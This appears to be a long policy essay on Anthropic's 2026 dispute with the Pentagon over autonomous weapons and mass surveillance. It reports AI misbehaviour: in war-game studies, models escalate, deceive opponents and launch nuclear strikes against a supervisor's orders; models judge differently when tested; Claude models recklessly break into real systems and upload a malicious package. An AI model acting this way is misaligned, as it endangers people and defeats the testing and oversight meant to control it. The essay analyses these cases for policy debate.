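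In that chain the language model doesn't aim the weapons, but if it misreads the order, the wrong people may die. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", which is narrower than the Pentagon's category because the Pentagon includes weapons with a human supervisor. Under a literal reading of his definition, Claude would be allowed to interpret orders for a supervised swarm. A restriction on autonomous weapons therefore covers only some of the ways an unreliable model could kill people, and perhaps not the most common ones.

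### The argument from unreliability

Anthropic's reasons come down to an argument with four premises:

1. Frontier models fail in ways that are hard to predict.
2. When a model controls lethal force, such failures are grave and irreversible.
3. The company that made the model knows its failures best.
4. A supplier should not sell a product for a use that it believes the product is unfit for.

If all four are true, a company that believes its model is unfit for autonomous weapons should not supply it for them, even to a customer who disagrees.

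Amodei described the conclusion as a matter of risk to both American troops and civilians. He also argued that without oversight, such weapons could not exercise the critical judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. The offer means that Anthropic's refusal depends at least partly on how well the technology works.

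The US District Court for the Northern District of California said that language models can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in their training data, and that the danger grows when the models act with little or no supervision.

The June memorandum distinguishes reliability from robustness, while Amodei's word "reliable" covers both. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A model might identify vehicles almost perfectly in clear test images but fail when the enemy covers its vehicles with nets or paints decoys. Robustness is the harder requirement because the enemy tries to create conditions that the designers didn't plan for.

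The gravity of a mistake justifies a high standard, but not one of zero errors. The directive calls for a level of risk that is acceptable "while meeting mission objectives" and notes that this does not mean never firing. A ship's defence system that holds fire too often will lose the ship. However, software calls for more caution than people in one respect, because soldiers' mistakes are mostly separate, while a thousand drones running the same model could all make the same mistake at about the same time.

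### What experiments and incidents show

In the best-known experiments, language models act as a national leader in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two of them. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, as military or foreign policy decision-makers in simulations with invasions and cyberattacks. All five escalated at the start by a statistically significant amount. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally used violence or even nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. Some deceived others without being told to, or launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger.

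Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, through simulated nuclear crises. Over more than 300 turns, all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). They also reasoned about their opponents' thinking and deceived them. Payne ran every simulation in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether prompts in another language could make models more restrained. If they can, that is worrying, because the language of an order has nothing to do with whether a strike is justified.

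These experiments are weak evidence about drones, because deciding whether to threaten a nuclear strike is a different task from telling a tank from a tractor, and a model in a war game may follow the conventions of war games. The findings on obedience and consistency are more relevant, since any weapon has to follow orders and shouldn't change its behaviour over irrelevant details. Xu's models disobeyed a supervisor. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' responses.

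The models Payne tested are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were not their makers' strongest models even in February, and all three companies have released better ones since. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends the testing of frontier models to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. Payne's results can't establish how Claude Fable 5.2 would behave in the same crisis. But models have escalated in experiments from three successive years, with newer models tested each time, so greater capability does not seem to prevent escalation by itself.

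Results from real events are more mixed. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models about the 2026 Middle East conflict as it unfolded, giving them only the information available at each moment. The models often reasoned well about strategy, but they were more dependable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones with many actors. The task was analysis rather than combat, but the pattern fits the history of autonomous weapons. They have worked best against radars and missiles, which are much less ambiguous targets than fighters who live among civilians in a town.

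Evidence from Anthropic's own models is closer to the case of a weapon, because the models took real actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

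The testers had given the models false information, and a person told that an attack was only an exercise might also have carried on for a while. But soldiers often receive false information too. An officer may tell a weapon that everyone has left a village, and the safety of anyone still there then depends on whether the weapon gives enough weight to signs of their presence. The incidents therefore support the premise that capable models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. They give less support to the premise that the maker knows its model best, since the failures surprised the maker too.

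### Who should test the model

The Pentagon can reply that it does not have to rely on a supplier's judgement of what a model can do. The directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, including a search for unexpected behaviour, and further tests when the software changes. The military also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as how its forces would use the weapon and how an enemy might try to confuse it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Commanders have reason to do so, because an unreliable weapon can kill their own troops.

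Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about the model but less about the battlefield. Neither kind of knowledge is enough by itself to certify a weapon. This is a good argument for the joint research that Anthropic proposed, and a weaker one for letting either side decide without the other's evidence.

The weight the Pentagon's testing deserves also depends on whether the tests happen. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that in March 2019, more than six years after the original directive, the Pentagon said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon of the relevant kind, or that the exemptions were generous. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel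 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A week after Trump ordered the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking in particular what would protect troops if it shortened testing (Gallego 2026).

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make much of the directive binding. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, fail-safes that restore manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but otherwise it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

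Language models would have trouble meeting existing standards. The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The government conceded in court that the workings of Claude and its competitors are opaque, and Anthropic has to train a new model to change the one the Pentagon has. If officials applied the directive strictly, it might well keep frontier models out of autonomous weapons even without a supplier's contract term forbidding that use. But the directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it or waive the review.

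Testing is also harder when a system can respond to being tested. A missile seeker may face different conditions in combat than on a test range, but it doesn't react to the test itself. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a reaction in its title. If a model's judgments change when it appears to be under evaluation, good scores give the buyer weaker evidence of how it will behave in the field.

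If the Pentagon has tested the model properly and disagrees with its maker, the supplier could disclose the faults it knows about and let the army decide. The principle that suppliers shouldn't sell unfit products mainly protects customers who can't judge for themselves, and an army with its own laboratories can. This is a good answer for soldiers, since their own government accepts the risk on their behalf. It works less well for foreign civilians, who have no say in the purchase or the test, so Anthropic's case is strongest when it rests on its duty to them.

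### Compared with whom

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who get tired and frightened and sometimes want revenge. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire while a target's identity is uncertain. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person could. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He thinks that machines, though imperfect, could one day break the laws of war less often than people do.

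A serious objection to any argument that only lists a model's mistakes is that soldiers make mistakes too. If a weapon killed half as many civilians by mistake as the soldiers it replaced, refusing to build it would lead to more civilian deaths. Anthropic would need to show that Claude is worse than the people who would otherwise make the decision. Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight could not match the judgment of professional troops, but his statement includes no measurements to support this.

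But Arkin had in mind a machine designed around the laws of war for limited tasks. A general-purpose language model is instead trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, and although it does not get frightened, it can reproduce what frightened or vengeful people write. The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people and found that the models' responses could be more aggressive. The people were experts in a simulation, not exhausted infantry, so the experiment doesn't refute Arkin, but it weakens the assumption that a machine without emotions will show more restraint.

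An army that can build an autonomous drone can usually build one that needs an operator's approval before it strikes. It may therefore be more useful to compare a model acting alone with a model supervised by a person who has time to check it than with a soldier under fire. Autonomy has the clearest advantage where the enemy jams the link to the operator or where an attack leaves no time for approval.

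### An argument with an expiry date

Amodei wrote about what "today's technology" can do, and models improve quickly. If Anthropic is refusing because models are unreliable, that reason should disappear once a model is reliable enough. But his statement did not set a reliability threshold or name a test that would satisfy Anthropic. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably suspect that the company would keep finding new objections however reliable models became, especially since Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict the company's values.

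The evidence so far does not suggest that greater capability alone will solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning gave no protection, and the 2026 break-ins involved models far stronger than any in the early war games. A more capable model can also do more damage when it misunderstands its situation. Waiting also has risks, because other countries may deploy such weapons first. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets without an operator. A company that relies on the reliability argument should therefore say which failures it measures and how low their rate must be, and repeat the measurement for each new model.

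### Objections that better models would not answer

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's best-known objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, however rarely they err. *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the principle that armies can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for such deaths. Sparrow then considers a case in which an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and they can't foresee everything that a system able to learn and choose will do. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the victims, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame him. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

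The Pentagon holds the human operator and the chain of command responsible, according to the defence official who spoke to NOTUS. This rule ensures that someone will face an inquiry, and it is clearly fair when a commander deploys a weapon he knows is faulty. Its fairness is harder to judge in Sparrow's case of a commander who took every reasonable precaution. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the officer who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack on vehicles he never saw.

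Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), dispute Sparrow's starting point. They argue that a weapon should above all distribute risk fairly, and that the state has a duty to regulate its design accordingly. People already accept that some deaths in war are accidents for which no individual deserves blame, such as when a well-maintained shell goes astray. This reply is convincing for a weapon whose failure rate engineers can measure, but much less so for a model that fails unpredictably, because a regulator cannot set a fair level of risk without knowing what the risk is. Better testing would narrow the gap in responsibility that worries Sparrow, but nobody would be to blame for some of the deaths a machine chose.

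Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the Senate bill, made a simpler objection: "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The person who fires a shell has a conscience and usually knows what the shell is aimed at. With an autonomous weapon, that person makes the moral decision earlier and knows less about who will die. Gallego fears that taking people out of such decisions would make it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. A more reliable weapon would make going to war easier still, because a government would have fewer mistakes to fear.

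A company that accepted Sparrow's argument would have to withhold even a model that almost never made mistakes. Anthropic did not base its refusal on this kind of objection, and it offered to help the Pentagon make models more reliable.

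## Whether AI surveillance and weapons remove a check on rulers

People who want to seize or abuse power have always needed help from soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse. If machines can do the surveillance and fighting, a ruler can manage without these people. Soldiers might refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters, but even a weapon that never made a mistake would carry it out. Better engineering makes this danger worse, because a more reliable weapon is more useful to a tyrant. On this argument, the people who build such machines shouldn't supply them without strong limits.

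Before modern AI, the philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote in "On Violence" that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by allowing "one man with a push button" to destroy anyone he liked. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reproduces the passage. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have. It describes the need for cooperation as "a natural check" on illegitimate power and warns that advanced AI could remove it.

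### When troops refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. He ordered them to drag lawmakers out, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. Citizens and lawmakers barricaded the entrances, and within two and a half hours the assembly had voted to demand an end to martial law. It lasted six hours. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly and that some actively resisted.

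Yoon's failure had other causes too. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the court that later convicted him of insurrection did not consider his plan very sophisticated and took into account efforts to restrain the use of live ammunition and direct force. Some senior officials did obey him. The Constitutional Court found that the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, carried out Yoon's orders although he clearly knew they were unlawful, Newsday reported.

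In 1952, South Korean president Syngman Rhee ignored a similar vote by the assembly. I-CONnect attributes the different outcome in 2024 to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded.

One person's refusal is rarely enough. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and his troops took part in the crackdown. Two years later in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Refusal works when a ruler runs out of willing replacements, which might never happen if he can use machines.

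Research on defections suggests that soldiers often consider who is likely to win as well as what is right. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns and found that nonviolent ones were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. This is probably partly because soldiers also desert governments that already look likely to fall. If Singh is right, machines could weaken this check on rulers long before they replaced every soldier. A ruler with a few thousand obedient drones looks more likely to win, which gives wavering officers a reason to stay loyal.

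Refusal also depends on the regime. Arendt admired Gandhi's nonviolent resistance to British rule, but thought that against Stalin or Hitler it would have ended in "massacre and submission", in a passage Bernstein quotes in *Violence*. History therefore supports only a modest version of the argument, that rulers always need helpers and helpers sometimes refuse. That is still a good reason to keep the check, because a ruler who can't be sure of his troops has to be more careful about what he orders.

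### Whether machines can replace the helpers

People have predicted the end of human soldiers before. Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, mentioned a forecast that robots would make them obsolete "within a very few years". Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, recalls a British analyst's 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the US military still had 1.28 million people on active duty. Ferguson argues that when evenly matched powers fight for survival, they keep escalating until only large numbers of people can settle the war. He thinks machines will make wars easier to start and harder to finish, but not much less bloody.

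Ferguson's argument is about war between states, however, and protesters have no radio jammers or air defences. A ruler needs far fewer machines to disperse a crowd than an army needs to hold a front, and he needs to replace only the people who are likely to refuse orders. Mechanics and programmers would still have to keep the drones working, and they could strike, but they would work far from the crowd and might not know what the next mission was.

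Perhaps AI systems could themselves act as a check by refusing orders. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that people normally reserve conscientious objection for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Claude's refusal could be useful even without such commitments, as long as it kept refusing under pressure. But a government that had the weights could retrain the model to obey. And because copies of a model tend to give the same answer, a false story that persuades one copy to fire will probably persuade the others.

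### How purchased records become a profile

The surveillance half of the argument doesn't depend on robots. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to location records that police obtain from phone companies. But agencies can also buy personal records from data brokers, and they have argued that they need no warrant to do so because they aren't forcing anyone to hand the data over. In his February statement, Amodei said the government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations this way. He added that the practice had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress, and that the intelligence agencies acknowledged the privacy concerns.

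Each record may reveal little by itself. Suppose an agency buys location data from phone apps, with a code for each phone instead of a name. One phone spends every night at the same house and most weekdays at a school. Property records give the owner's name, and the school's website lists her as a teacher. Another broker sells browsing histories under the same codes, so the agency learns that she has been reading about strike law and a medical condition. Her phone was at a protest in March, next to a phone that spends its nights across town. The agency can identify the second phone's owner in the same way and link the two people.

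Ordinary database software can already make some of these matches. A language model can also read material that doesn't fit into a table, such as online comments or the minutes of a union meeting. It can judge whether "J. Ortiz" in one record is the Juana Ortiz in another, summarise what it finds, and answer questions such as which teachers in the district have criticised the governor. Some of its matches will be wrong, but an official may act on a false profile as readily as on an accurate one.

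Cost limits how many people an agency can watch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency wants to keep profiles of a million adults up to date. Updating one profile by hand takes eight hours a month, so an analyst who works 160 hours a month can follow 20 people. The agency needs 50,000 analysts, at $10,000 a month each.

Then the agency buys a model that updates each profile for 50 cents a month and flags 0.5% of them for a person to check. Checking 5,000 profiles for 15 minutes each takes 1,250 hours, enough work for eight analysts. If the model flags 5% instead, the agency needs 79 analysts.

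| Invented example: one million adults | By hand | Model flags 0.5% | Model flags 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50,000 | 8 | 79 |
| Total cost per month | $500 million | $580,000 | $1.29 million |
| Cost per person watched per month | $500 | $0.58 | $1.29 |

When watching one person costs $500 a month, an agency needs a reason to choose someone, but at about a dollar it can watch everyone and look for reasons afterwards. Among 50,000 analysts, some will probably object, work slowly or talk to a journalist. A director who needs only 79 can pick them for their loyalty, so cheap surveillance removes the analysts' chance to refuse, much as drones remove the chance for soldiers to refuse.

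### Amodei's case for limits

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. AI could remove that limit through autonomous weapons, surveillance, personalized propaganda, and strategic advice on taking and keeping power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, and second about democracies with advanced AI. Democracies have laws that prevent the army and intelligence agencies from turning on their own people, but he fears that AI tools could get around those laws because they need very few operators.

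His example for surveillance is a government that records everything people say in public, such as conversations on street corners. He thinks this would probably be constitutional in the United States. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but an AI system could transcribe them all and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. This is why a promise to obey the law does not satisfy him. Legislators could leave a practice legal because it was too laborious to do much harm, and AI could then make it dangerous without any change in the law.

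Amodei argues in his essay that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He draws "bright red lines" against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, but not against autonomous weapons, because democracies have legitimate uses for them, including the defence of Ukraine. He asks for "extreme care and scrutiny" with these weapons, mainly because he fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The essay therefore supports Anthropic's limit on surveillance more strongly than its limit on weapons.

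The concern about surveillance also applies sooner than the one about weapons. Language models can already read and sort records. The army Amodei imagines has millions or even billions of armed drones, controlled by an AI far more capable than Claude was in early 2026. A supplier could reasonably refuse to help with mass surveillance today and put off deciding about weapons work until such an army is closer, unless it expects to have less bargaining power by then.

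### Enemies abroad and citizens at home

If democracies refuse to build these tools, they may face autocracies that have them. In his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a country three years behind a rival in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, but within limits that protect their own citizens.

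Such limits on surveillance need not weaken a democracy much abroad. Anthropic's restriction covered mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. An agency could still use Claude to investigate a foreign spy. It would lose the ability to search everyone's records for suspects it doesn't yet know about, and some officials would consider that a real loss. But a government looking for its critics would use the same kind of search.

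For weapons, the argument supports a narrower restriction than the one Anthropic insisted on. Using a drone against an invading army doesn't remove citizens' protection against their own government. Amodei now proposes a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, but accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies. Anthropic's contract term excluded both domestic and foreign use, and the company has to justify the foreign exclusion mainly by claiming that its models are unreliable.

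A drone bought for a foreign war can also fly over an American city. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the US military as a police force, but a president planning a coup would already intend to break the law. In the past, he would also have needed soldiers willing to break it with him. A ban on domestic use therefore needs enforcement that doesn't depend on the commander's good intentions. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority. An enemy might also try to trigger the switch, so engineers would have to secure it without giving control of it to the people it is meant to restrain.

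### Courts, legislatures and suppliers

Many people who dislike mass surveillance would rather not depend on a supplier to prevent it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. But EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to a system in which a few powerful people settle Americans' privacy in "closed-door contract negotiations", and it blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. A law would be better than a contract term in most respects because it would bind every supplier, so it would still apply if an agency changed vendors. Amodei agrees that Congress should stop agencies from buying data to get around warrant requirements.

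South Korea's experience also shows how much legislatures and courts depend on people refusing to cooperate. The assembly could vote because the soldiers did not clear the chamber in time. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, and a criminal court sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026, though both sides have appealed. The attempt to take over the assembly had already failed when the judges ruled, although Just Security calls the judiciary "the final brake". If machines had carried out Yoon's orders promptly, there might have been no vote for the courts to defend. A law against misusing AI is more likely to work if some of the people whose help is needed to break it, including those who supply the tools, can refuse.

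Giving suppliers that role creates another danger. A company that could switch off an army's tools during a war would have power nobody elected it to use, and its own insiders might want to seize control. Amodei lists AI companies among the threats, though he admits this is awkward to say as the head of one. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no such switch. The danger would be greater with a supplier that ran the military's models on its own servers. An army can read a restriction in a contract and buy from someone else if it objects, but it may not find out about a hidden switch until the supplier has used it.

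## Whether a company may limit what an elected government does

American voters choose the president and Congress, who decide when the country goes to war, but they do not choose Anthropic's chief executive. When Anthropic refused to sell Claude for two of the uses the Pentagon wanted, Hegseth posted an objection to "unelected tech executives" deciding the future of the armed forces. Trump, in his own post, accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted both posts in full. Apart from the insults, the posts contain a serious argument that other people have made more carefully.

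### The case for leaving it to elected officials

Officials whom voters can remove should make decisions about war, because those decisions can kill people and commit a whole country. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use of its product takes part of the decision away from those officials. The supplier's managers answer to a board and investors, and the more the army needs the product, the more their conditions restrict the army.

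Palmer Luckey founded the weapons maker Anduril, so he has a commercial interest in this question. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports his view that a defence company wants a "corporatocracy" if it sets stricter limits than the law does on who it sells to. In a post that the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Luckey also asks what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive", and whether a carrier group is defensive if it is parked off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Somebody has to answer such questions, perhaps during a war, and a supplier that wrote the restriction may expect a say.

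Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI, according to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon. It said it kept the same two limits as Anthropic, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* reports that OpenAI let the Pentagon define both terms. Leaving the definitions to the Pentagon is consistent with a preference for elected government, though it also helped OpenAI win the deal.

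The America First Policy Institute argues that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the country's future and then decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026), the institute's chief legal officer objects to leaving control of operations to a "private permission structure".

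The best example of what these critics fear is Elon Musk's refusal in 2022 of a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Even if he was right, one businessman had decided whether an army could carry out an operation. The following year Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime before it could rely on them.

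People use this argument to support three different claims:

- The government may buy from another supplier.
- The government may refuse to buy unless the supplier drops its conditions.
- The government may punish a company that declines, or force it to supply.

The first two leave the company free to walk away, but the third does not.

### Buying from another supplier

Both sides in court accepted that the government may buy elsewhere, and so do most outside commentators. Former judges who supported Anthropic wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to the Texas television station KVIA. In MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026), former officials say that the company may configure its products as it likes for lawful uses and that the department may refuse to buy them. AFPI also accepts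 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it objects when a company becomes embedded in military systems and keeps a veto over lawful operations.

"Veto" is a strong word for what Anthropic did. A president's veto can stop a bill from becoming law, whereas Anthropic only withheld its own product. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts that allowed all lawful purposes, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026). Declining to sell something to an army is also very different from commanding it, though Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, claimed that Amodei wanted "to personally control" the military.

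But a company's refusal constrains a government more when there is no good substitute. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only language model available for classified work. An officer who relied on it could not have immediately switched to another model. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to keep several suppliers and to settle their terms before it depends on any of them.

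### Buying without conditions

Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule goes beyond the freedom to choose among suppliers, because it excludes every supplier that wants to keep a usage restriction, however narrow. Ball agrees that it "does not sound right" for private companies to limit the military's use of technology, but points out that thousands of them do. A telecommunications company may forbid the use of its system in certain countries, as Starlink does. A manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for particular conditions, or keep the right to reuse and resell the know-how behind a weapon.

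Intellectual property restrictions can also affect operations. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) explains that the Pentagon needs its contractors to grant it the rights to modify an AI system before it can adapt the system to a new threat without them. The military sometimes resists such restrictions. In April 2025 Hegseth told the Army to seek contract changes that would give it a "right to repair" where suppliers' intellectual property rules kept soldiers from maintaining their own equipment. Buyers and sellers normally settle such disagreements by changing their contracts.

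Ball distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer sets a technical limit if it says that its jet is not certified above a certain altitude and that flying higher will void the warranty. The commander can still take that risk. If the manufacturer instead says that the air force may not fly the jet above that altitude, it has set a policy limit. Ball thinks the military probably should not accept policy limits and companies should not try to set them. But he notes that no law draws this line, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations accepted Anthropic's terms before the Pentagon changed its mind.

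Anthropic's two limits fall on different sides of Ball's line. The weapons limit was largely technical, so the company could have replaced it with a warning and let commanders decide whether to accept the risk. That would have answered most of the democratic objection, though not the concern for foreign civilians. Anthropic also gave a technical reason for the surveillance limit, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it objected mainly that such surveillance was wrong even when legal, and better engineering would not change that.

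Congress itself has encouraged the military to buy on suppliers' terms. Four technology trade associations describe the system in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Since 1994 the law has required agencies to buy commercial technology wherever practicable, to save time and avoid development costs. These purchases traditionally use the seller's ordinary terms, plus clauses required by law or consistent with normal commercial practice. In its defence law for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to use more commercial technology.

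Elected lawmakers built a purchasing system around suppliers' conditions, so it is hard to argue that such conditions are undemocratic in themselves. Still, a preference for commercial products doesn't oblige the Pentagon to accept every condition.

The Pentagon has a stronger case against conditions that can change during an operation. Officers can plan around a written limit if they know it before they buy, but not around a supplier that decides case by case, as Musk did over Crimea. Ball reports that the Pentagon feared Anthropic could add restrictions at any time. A contract could have ruled that out and still kept the two original limits. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) takes a similar approach, rejecting "private sovereignty" over national defence but recommending that government contracts include limits on scope, audits and enforceable remedies.

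In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey says that somebody could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies" by raising them in the right way. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the United States could not possibly accept such terms. It suggests that personal distrust mattered in the dispute as well as principle.

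### Punishing or compelling a company

Ball thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and said publicly that it would not accept such limits. To avoid being bound by them through other suppliers, it could have written a new procurement rule barring contractors from agreeing to them on classified AI work. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Ball sees this as an attack on private property. He imagines the military asking Google for everyone's search data and threatening the company with the same label if it refused. Google would not really be free to refuse, because doing so could ruin it.

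Most of Anthropic's supporters in court focused on the punishment. They included 22 former high-ranking military officials, some of them former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy (Newsday, 2026). The group objected to "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership", as quoted in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). They also warned that the designation could damage the military's partnerships with technology companies and make it harder to equip troops.

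Microsoft, a Pentagon contractor, asked for a pause and a negotiated settlement, and pointed out that the department had agreed terms with OpenAI. Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI went further and endorsed Anthropic's limits, because they thought no current AI system could safely choose whom to kill. The number of briefs on Anthropic's side is good evidence that the designation alarmed people with experience of defence and technology, but weaker evidence that many of them want suppliers to restrict what the military does.

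Forcing a company to supply a product would go further than punishing it. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make AI developers hand over safety information. Nolan observes that using the act to make Anthropic produce an unrestricted Claude would come closer to nationalising the company. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition.

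EFF argues that the First Amendment bars the government from coercing a company into rewriting its code for government purposes. The free-speech groups that filed with EFF compared changing Claude's answers to making a person express someone else's opinion. Judge Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but she left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. A company that refused a government demand without criticizing the government publicly might therefore have a weaker case.

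Thompson gives the bluntest defence of government force against Anthropic. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that important, Anthropic is building a power that could one day rival the US military, and no government will tolerate a rival inside its borders. He concludes that the company must accept "a subservient position" and leave decisions about its models to Congress and the President, because otherwise the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

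Thompson agrees with Luckey about democracy, but says that his argument is "much more basic and brutal" and does not depend on that point. The argument is plausible as a prediction of how powerful states behave, but it does not show that they are right to behave this way, since a dictator could make the same argument. It is also premature, because Thompson accepts that today's models don't rival the US military.

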